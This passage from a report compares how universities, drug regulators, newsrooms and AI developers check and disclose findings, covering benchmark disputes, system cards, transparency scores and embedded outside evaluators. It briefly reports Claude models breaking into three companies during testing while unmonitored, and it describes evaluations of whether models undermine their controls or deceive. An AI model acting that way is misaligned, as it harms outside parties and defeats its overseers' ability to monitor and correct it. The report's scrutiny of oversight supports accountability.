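This is a broad measure. Having written a paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago is a much weaker interest than a salary from Meta, and some journals might not require an author to disclose it. But public records also miss a lot. When the researchers compared them with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The industry-linked papers also got about twice as much attention in the press and in policy documents, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not say why.

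Ties to industry do not prove that the findings are wrong. Industry-linked work was unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the worry that companies steer attention towards their users, but companies might also have more to offer researchers who study users.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways companies can shape a literature without bribing anyone. They can keep unwelcome internal studies private, publish the flattering ones, design studies that are unlikely to detect harm, and fund academics who already hold convenient views. One of the paper's examples is the choice of significance level. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold in a study of the company's benefits to well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election,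 Meta and its academic partners used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, a result that failed the strict test but would have passed the lenient one.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the election researchers had recorded their plan in advance and correcting for many outcomes is good practice. The lenient study is more worrying. But the comparison shows how a company could make its product look better, even with correct calculations, by applying the strict method only to possible harms.

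### Drug companies

Drug companies face much stricter checks, and most of these followed a disaster. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid and never tested for safety. The next year Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world, Congress also required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works.

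A company must now submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. When the company applies to sell the drug, it hands over data on individual patients, and the FDA's statisticians analyze the data themselves. The agency also inspects some of the trial sites and must approve the label's wording. If Alder's filter were a drug, reviewers would find the 60% figure in the raw results even if the company's summary left it out.

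For decades these checks did little for anyone who relied on medical journals. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what the drugs' makers had published. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. Of the 36 it considered negative or doubtful, they published only 3 as such, presented 11 as positive and left 22 unpublished. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

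In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help children and teenagers and seemed to make some of them suicidal. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A register entry records that a trial exists and what it will measure, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear or the researchers change what they measure. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the US government's register rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

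The editors had no legal power, but companies wanted to publish in their journals. In 2007, Congress passed a law that requires sponsors of most trials of approved drugs to post the results, good or bad, within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors that fail to do so risk fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Many sponsors did not meet the legal requirement to report trial results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) looked at 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. The FDA had not fined any sponsor for failing to report.

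Companies were more likely than universities to report trial results on time. Their odds were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the federal government, most of which are universities and hospitals. The difference was even larger in Europe, where *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre et al., 2018) found results for 68% of companies' trials and 11% of other sponsors'. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked 72 NIH-funded trials and found that researchers had reported results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH had kept funding the researchers who broke the rule.

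The figures are weak evidence that drug companies are more honest than professors. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few, probably because they employ people to meet such deadlines. A drug company also has a reason to comply because it needs the FDA's approval for its next product. But the figures do show that an institution with a public-spirited mission still needs someone whose job is to file the results.

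There is some evidence that the rules improved the science. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials, all of which were registered in advance. Registration may not explain the whole difference, since ordinary treatment also improved over those years and gave new drugs less room to do better.

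Regulators' findings still don't always reach the public. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including falsified data. Only 3 of the 78 resulting papers mentioned the problems. The FDA had access that independent researchers lack, but it had not told the journals' readers what it found.

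Penalties can be heavy when the government does pursue a company. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2012 and paid $3 billion in all. One charge was that it had failed to report safety data to the FDA about Avandia, a diabetes drug.

### Newsrooms

Most people would learn about the university team's filter from a news story, which often starts with a press release. A press officer writes the release, usually with the scientists' approval. A reporter reads it, ideally reads the paper too, and asks an expert who had no part in the research. An editor then decides whether the story is sound. No outside body has to approve the story, and American courts would almost never let one block it.

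Exaggeration often begins before a reporter is involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, claims of cause and effect based only on correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from animal research.

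| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reporters add some exaggeration of their own, but they mostly repeat what universities send them. The true amount of exaggeration may be higher, because Sumner and colleagues measured it against the published paper and would have missed any in the paper itself. They found no sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage. The study was observational, so it couldn't prove that changing a release would change the news.

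In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams and colleagues (2019) tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news headlines. They took 312 health press releases from nine press offices and randomly chose some to edit, matching the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence or adding a warning about cause and effect. Press officers didn't always keep the edits, and many unedited releases were already careful. The difference between the assigned groups was therefore small, with 56% of news headlines matching the evidence in the edited group and 52% in the other. When releases went out with careful headlines, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 32% for the rest, but that comparison is no longer fully random. The careful releases got as much coverage as the others, so universities and companies can't easily defend hype by saying they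 need it to get noticed.

Newspapers only partly deserve their good reputation for corrections. The Washington Post corrected its story on OpenAI's robot hand. But Scott Maier (2007), in *Setting the Record Straight*, asked people who had appeared in stories in ten American newspapers whether the facts were right. They found factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of those stories. Often nobody had complained, and some of the reported errors may not have been errors, but readers still can't assume that a story is accurate because it hasn't been corrected.

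Serious newspapers also separate the staff who sell advertising from the staff who write the news. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times published a magazine issue about a new sports arena and secretly agreed to split the issue's advertising profits with the arena. More than 300 of its journalists signed a protest, the publisher apologised, and the newspaper printed a long investigation of its own conduct. No law forbade the deal. The rule worked because the journalists regarded it as their own and were willing to embarrass their employer over it.

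American law punishes newspapers mainly through libel suits, which protect the reputations of people and companies but not the accuracy of science. Since 1964, public officials have had to prove that a publisher knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Few plaintiffs can prove this, but those who can may win large sums. Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million in 2023, after internal messages showed that people at the network privately disbelieved the election-fraud claims it was broadcasting. Nobody could sue a newspaper for libel for falsely stating that an AI filter works, because the statement defames nobody.

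The main differences between the three come out as follows.

| | Universities | Drug companies | Newsrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before publication | Peer reviewers, and an ethics board if people take part | The FDA can stop a trial, and must approve the drug and its label | The newsroom's own editors |
| Independent access to the evidence | Only if the authors share their data and code | The FDA gets data on individual patients and can inspect trial sites | Rare, partly because reporters protect their sources |
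| Duty to report bad results | None, except for clinical trials | Legal duty to post the results of most trials of approved drugs | None in law |
| Correction | Journals can correct or retract, but often take years | The FDA can order new warnings or withdraw approval | Voluntary, and often quick once an editor accepts the error |
| Sanction | Loss of federal funding for proven misconduct | Refusal of approval, fines and prosecution | Libel damages and loss of reputation |

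### Where strict rules come from

Universities generally describe themselves in nobler terms than drug companies do, but legislators set much looser rules for them. The strictest requirements came after people had died or been seriously harmed, and they applied to organisations whose products the public could not test for itself. Governments also needed a way to enforce them. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and federal agencies can cut off a university's grants. When medical editors wanted trials registered, they could refuse to publish unregistered ones.

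Newspapers fit this pattern less well. They are powerful and their false reports can do great harm, but governments leave them alone because a government that could license the news could silence its critics. That argument supports a developer's right to express opinions about AI, but it applies much less to specific claims about a product the developer sells.

Charities are a better test of whether professed virtue leads to stricter rules, because the law requires them to have a public purpose. In return for tax exemption, American charities must not distribute profits to insiders, and most, though not churches, must publish an annual return with their finances and top salaries. These rules are stricter than those for a private company and follow from the mission, but they are about money. No general rule requires a charity to show that its programmes work or to publish studies that found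 they didn't. In some ways charities are regulated less strictly than businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which took action over exaggerated claims about an AI detector, has no authority over most non-profits under its main statute.

The professions offer more support for the idea that those who claim to serve others should meet a higher standard. Doctors and lawyers say they have a duty to their patients and clients, and both face licensing boards that can end their careers. However, a doctor who refused to take an oath would need the same licence and owe patients the same care. Disasters have prompted laws here too. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children.

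One legal rule does make the standard depend on what a professional claims. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on injuries, professionals must show the skill that is normal in their field unless they have said they have more or less. A surgeon who advertises exceptional skill can therefore be held to a higher standard than an ordinary surgeon. The rule is a good precedent for holding Alder to a higher standard if it says its safety testing is unusually rigorous, but a poor one if it only promises to benefit humanity, because that promise is about its intentions rather than its skill.

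Universities are also a weak benchmark. In August 2026, an OpenAI researcher said that people at leading AI laboratories hardly read conference papers any more because too many contain exaggerated or faked results. 机器之心 quoted a commenter who responded that the companies had hired academics and built on openly published work while submitting less and less of their own to peer review. Both the researcher and the commenter may be right. A developer could do better than the average ICML paper by releasing working code and putting its worst result in the summary. It would still fall far short of the standard for drug companies, which have to give a regulator their raw data and report the trials that failed.

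## How AI developers' findings reach the public

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer mostly decides which of its experiments outsiders hear about. Its findings usually pass through five steps, and outsiders see almost nothing of the first two.

| Step | Who checks, and for what | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | The research team checks its own work | Failed runs, dropped tests and changes of plan |
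| Internal review | Managers, lawyers and press officers look for errors, trade secrets, dangerous details and embarrassment | Papers that the company delayed or blocked |
| Blog post, system card or preprint | Usually nobody outside has to approve it, though outside evaluators test some models first | Raw data, full test logs and often the model itself |
| Press coverage | Reporters and the experts they call, often within hours | The same, since the experts have only the company's text |
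| Use in policy or sales | Officials and customers, a few of whom run their own tests | How much a decision depended on the company's claim |

California's SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but no official has to approve a system card before a developer publishes it. Researchers also post papers online as preprints before peer review, and the moderators of preprint servers don't check whether the results are right. Most outside scrutiny therefore comes after publication, from journalists, rival researchers and people working in their spare time.

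### Findings that stay inside the company

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped a paper in which its Gemini model compared badly with OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

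An embargo on a new training method delays its publication without distorting the published evidence. Blocking an unflattering comparison is worse, because the published papers then make Gemini look better than the company's own evidence does. Drug companies distorted the record on antidepressants in the same way by leaving failed trials unpublished. But the claim that the company blocked such a paper about Gemini comes from one unnamed employee.

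OpenAI faced a similar accusation over its economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company after writing to colleagues that their team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Other people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

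Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but awkward for a research team, because a finding about job losses can be true and useful before anyone has a solution. Outsiders cannot count the papers that either company held back, or correct them, because the claims were never published.

### What the published reports leave out

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The questions covered topics such as training data sources, risk testing methods and whistleblower protections. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

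Companies' average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The drop since then exaggerates the change, because the team rewrote the test, with 55 new questions, only 9 unchanged ones, and several that became stricter. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic didn't submit one, so the team gathered the information itself. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so this may have lowered Anthropic's score. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information that they had published before.

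Companies can gain points on this index by publishing their water use or organisation chart, which wouldn't help anyone check a finding. The more important result for scientific conduct is that companies tend to publish test scores but often say little about how they got them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap matters because a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. Wan and colleagues followed good practice themselves by disclosing that, after they finalised the scores, one of the team took a job at Google.

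A developer can publish many results without explaining why they support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, made this complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why it still placed o3 below its danger threshold.

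Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but didn't compare them with human scores. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. On biological risks, none of the three developers made clear which results would have changed its conclusions. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much the tests should increase their confidence that the models were safe.

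Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives the model poor tools, or only one try, will underestimate it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can make this much difference. If a model succeeds on 15% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A person misusing a model can usually try again. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked bad examples because companies publish too little for a systematic study, so his examples don't show how common the problem is.

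About three months later the companies had changed their argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now conceded that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, and based their safety claims instead on filters, like Alder's, and on security against theft of the models. He thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind had given almost no information about its filters, and xAI hadn't said what its "filters" were or how well they worked.

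Other reviewers have found partial progress since. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and still recommended more openness where reporting was limited. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that set out an argument about the danger of AI automating research. The evaluation group METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that one part of the evidence, a survey about use of the model, provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published its reasoning as well as its conclusion, as Stein-Perlman had wanted.

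### Announcements and corrections

Announcements of new models have a long record of misleading readers, not always on purpose. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model that people came to rate below OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 for most uses. A reader who trusted the announcement would not have expected this. The article also points out that even developers find it hard to know how good a model is.

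In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see a large fraction of its problems and solutions. OpenAI had also apparently told Epoch AI not to reveal the funding until the day it unveiled o3.

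Mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about the link. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025, about a month after the demonstration. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI kept back a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen so that Epoch AI could test models independently.

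Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and its score may have been fair. But readers in December would have assumed FrontierMath was independent, although OpenAI had paid for it and had many of the answers. A medical journal would expect authors to disclose such an interest, and OpenAI and Epoch AI should both have disclosed OpenAI's role prominently from the start.

Some of OpenAI's scores also differed from those that outsiders later obtained. *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* (Marcus, 2025) lists two examples. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 32% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI had also reported 75% for o3 on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles. The ARC team couldn't finish testing the most powerful released version because it kept timing out, and got 56% from a weaker one. Neither gap proves that OpenAI's numbers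 were false. OpenAI had let o3-mini use a programming tool, for instance, and an unfinished test doesn't show what the model would have scored. But a customer might have assumed that the model on sale would perform like the one in the demonstration.

OpenAI made its worst public mistake of this kind in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president of the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems, which was useful literature search but not new mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post within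 days.

Bloom could correct Weil quickly because anyone could read the old papers. The public took longer to learn about the FrontierMath funding because disclosure depended on a contractor being willing to complain. Outsiders may never learn what was in DeepMind's blocked papers. How fast a developer corrects an error is a poor measure of its honesty, because it also depends on how much other people can see.

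### The Mythos cyber claims

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the main claims: the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance, at costs as low as $50 a run.

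According to the blog Prepare for AI, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that when Anthropic reports security work, it often omits both a false-positive rate and a comparison with existing automated security tools. She also argued that the company's "safety first" image lets it present withholding a public release as a public service, although this prevents experts from checking its findings.

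The missing false-positive rate is a serious gap. If a tool flags 1,000 possible flaws and only 100 are real, engineers have to work through 900 false alarms, and an older tool might have found the same 100 flaws with less trouble. A software maker can test a working attack by running it, so outsiders could confirm that Mythos had found particular flaws. But they needed Anthropic's records to judge how efficiently it had found them.

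Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The review found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The figures Khlaaf said were missing would have helped to clarify this.

Governments can't always wait for such reviews. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days, citing national security. The department may have had its own evidence, but an exaggerated claim about hacking could have led to a needless suspension, and an understated one could have left the public exposed.

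### Proofs that a computer can check

A developer's work is much easier to judge when readers can check it without the developer's help, as they can in mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test made up of research questions. OpenAI admitted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

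In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models did answer an Erdős question, from 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the company privately sent the proof to outside mathematicians to check before announcing it. Nine of them, including Bloom, wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. This was much better conduct than Weil's post seven months earlier, and the result was much more impressive.

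Mathematicians can't check hundreds of papers at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI had warned that some results without a computer-checkable version could have issues, and Fortnow (2026) repeats this warning in *OpenAI Math Collection*. Many of the papers, but not all, had such a version.

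Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent final error rate, but one day was far too short to find all the mistakes. OpenAI announced the withdrawals promptly, gave the reason, and keeps the earlier versions of its papers public, which is faster and more open than most journals.

OpenAI also reported how often the model had failed. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. When OpenAI published ten impressive results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success, so readers couldn't judge the model's success rate.

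Outsiders still couldn't use the model. In September, an independent panel of mathematicians that had advised OpenAI had asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. It wanted them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave an average cost for the results and published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt, but readers couldn't confirm this.

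The strongest example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any referee to read, but it was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version.

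In Lean, a mathematician writes out both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and what came before. A wrong sign that broke the argument would make the check fail. Anyone can run the check, and people have written separate kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to mislead everybody.

Somebody still has to read the theorem, since a perfect proof of the wrong statement would be useless. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis that every zero of a particular function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has a real part of ½. Readers have to understand that statement and the definitions behind it, but they don't have to read the proof.

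They don't have to trust Alpöge either. Anthropic had filed to sell shares in October and could gain from the announcement, but that has no bearing on whether the proof is valid. This is about as close as anyone has come to practicing Merton's universalism, the norm that scientific claims should be judged without regard to who makes them.

The Lean check covers only the theorem, though. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean can't confirm that account, or show how many attempts failed or what the work cost. Investors and legislators probably care more about those questions than about the theorem, and they have to rely on Alpöge and Anthropic for the answers.

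Most safety claims cannot be proved mathematically. A proof needs exact definitions, and nobody has an exact definition of a "dangerous request". Whether Alder's filter is safe also depends on what attackers will try next year, which no proof can settle. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that a slight change to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. They have no comparable proof that a large model will not help someone make a weapon.

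Developers could still let others check parts of a safety claim. If Alder published its 50 disguised requests, the answers and its grading rules, anyone could check the 60% figure. If publishing the requests would be dangerous, an outside group could keep its own secret test, as Epoch AI did with part of FrontierMath.

### Reasons for speed and secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish like universities. They release new models every few months, so a journal that took a year to review a system card would be judging a model that hardly anyone still used. The public also benefits from learning quickly about a new danger. But speed does not excuse lapses that would have taken little time to avoid. Weil could have asked Bloom about the Erdős problems in one message. OpenAI's private review of the unit-distance proof shows that a company can get an outside opinion and still make its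 own announcement. Naming the organisation that paid for a test takes no extra time.

Competition is the usual reason for secrecy. If Google DeepMind published every new method immediately, its rivals could copy the methods without paying for the research. This justifies keeping some training methods private, at least for a while. But publishing an unfavourable comparison with GPT-4 would only help OpenAI's advertising, not its technology, so competition doesn't justify hiding such results. Competition also doesn't force companies to disclose as little as they do. In the transparency index, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, as well as some things OpenAI didn't, while competing with it for the same customers. IBM's score of 95 is weaker evidence, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't racing to build the most powerful model.

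Safety can be a good reason to withhold findings. Anthropic would have been reckless to publish attacks on flaws that nobody had yet repaired, and a full list of the prompts that get past a biological filter could help a terrorist. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a false-positive rate, a sample size, a grading rule for harmless examples, or the number of failed experiments. A developer that withholds information on safety grounds should be able to say how a malicious reader could use it, because otherwise the secrecy mainly protects the company.

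### Comparing developers with and without a stated mission

Reporters and rivals watch OpenAI more closely than almost any other company. It also publishes a great deal of research, and a company that published none would have nothing to retract. These cases therefore don't show that developers with noble missions behave worse than others, or that OpenAI behaves worst of all.

Other developers have made comparable mistakes. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said within days that Meta should have been clearer. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta has also underestimated what a model can do. According to AI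 Lab Watch, other researchers raised the score on a set of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100% by eliciting the model's abilities properly.

A developer's stated mission doesn't predict how quickly it publishes safety information either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to do the same after releasing Grok 4 that July.

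On the transparency index, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI average 40.7 points, the same as the other ten companies. Among those ten, IBM and two smaller companies that sell to businesses score between 66 and 95, while the other seven score 39 or lower. The tie is probably a coincidence, since one group has only three companies, but it is not evidence that a mission makes a company more or less open.

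In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six developers between a D+ and a D−. But the institute campaigns on AI risk, and this grade partly reflects whether companies answered its survey and endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. Doing so shows agreement with the institute, or at least courtesy, more than good research. The panel also thought that statements about safety by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' actions, and it concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

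It is hard to say which AI companies lack a mission. xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe, and Meta has promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". The three companies with the clearest promises to humanity are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write system cards and the most reason to expect lawsuits. Any difference between them and other companies in how they report findings might be due to these factors rather than their promises.

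The evidence therefore can't show whether a stated mission makes lapses more or less common. To find out, researchers would need to randomly sample published claims from each developer and check them all in the same way, as SAI and others have started to do with conference papers. They would also need to know what each company decided not to publish.

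## What outside evaluators can see and publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work in their offices and examine models and records that the companies don't publish. These evaluators can find things that a system card leaves out. How much the public learns depends on the terms of access, which each company negotiates with the evaluators it picks.

### How an outside evaluation works

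Suppose Alder invites an outside group to examine its filter. They first have to agree on a question. Alder will look better if the group asks how many plainly worded requests the filter stops than if it asks whether a determined person can get past it. Alder then decides how much access to give the group, from an ordinary customer account to the records of its own tests. Somebody has to pay for the staff and the computing. Alder usually reads the draft before publication, and may correct errors, ask for cuts or ask for time to fix a problem.

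Paying evaluators creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models since GPT-4. According to a Stan Ventures summary of its 2025 terms, OpenAI gave assessors funding or subsidised computing, but never made this support depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, though an evaluator that depends on such contracts still has a reason not to annoy the client.

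Letting a developer respond to a draft does little harm if readers can see what changed. When Anthropic planned revisions to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) updated its review to cover them, but also published the original and explained the differences.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it. The risk also depends on how well the developer monitors the model, which nobody can find out by questioning it. Apollo Research, a safety group, was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

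Others without that interest have made similar points. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said the tests that companies publish before a release may not have been "representative" of how the companies use the model. Anthropic has said that when its Claude models broke into three companies during testing, they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

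### What the companies agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman promised similar access to OpenAI on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

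Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, however, that both companies had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person said the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

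Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six had company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the six METR employees.

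On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the AI research company Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

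| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risk, starting with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
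| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
| What the evaluator can say about those limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether they mattered to the findings | The conditions and limits of its work | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

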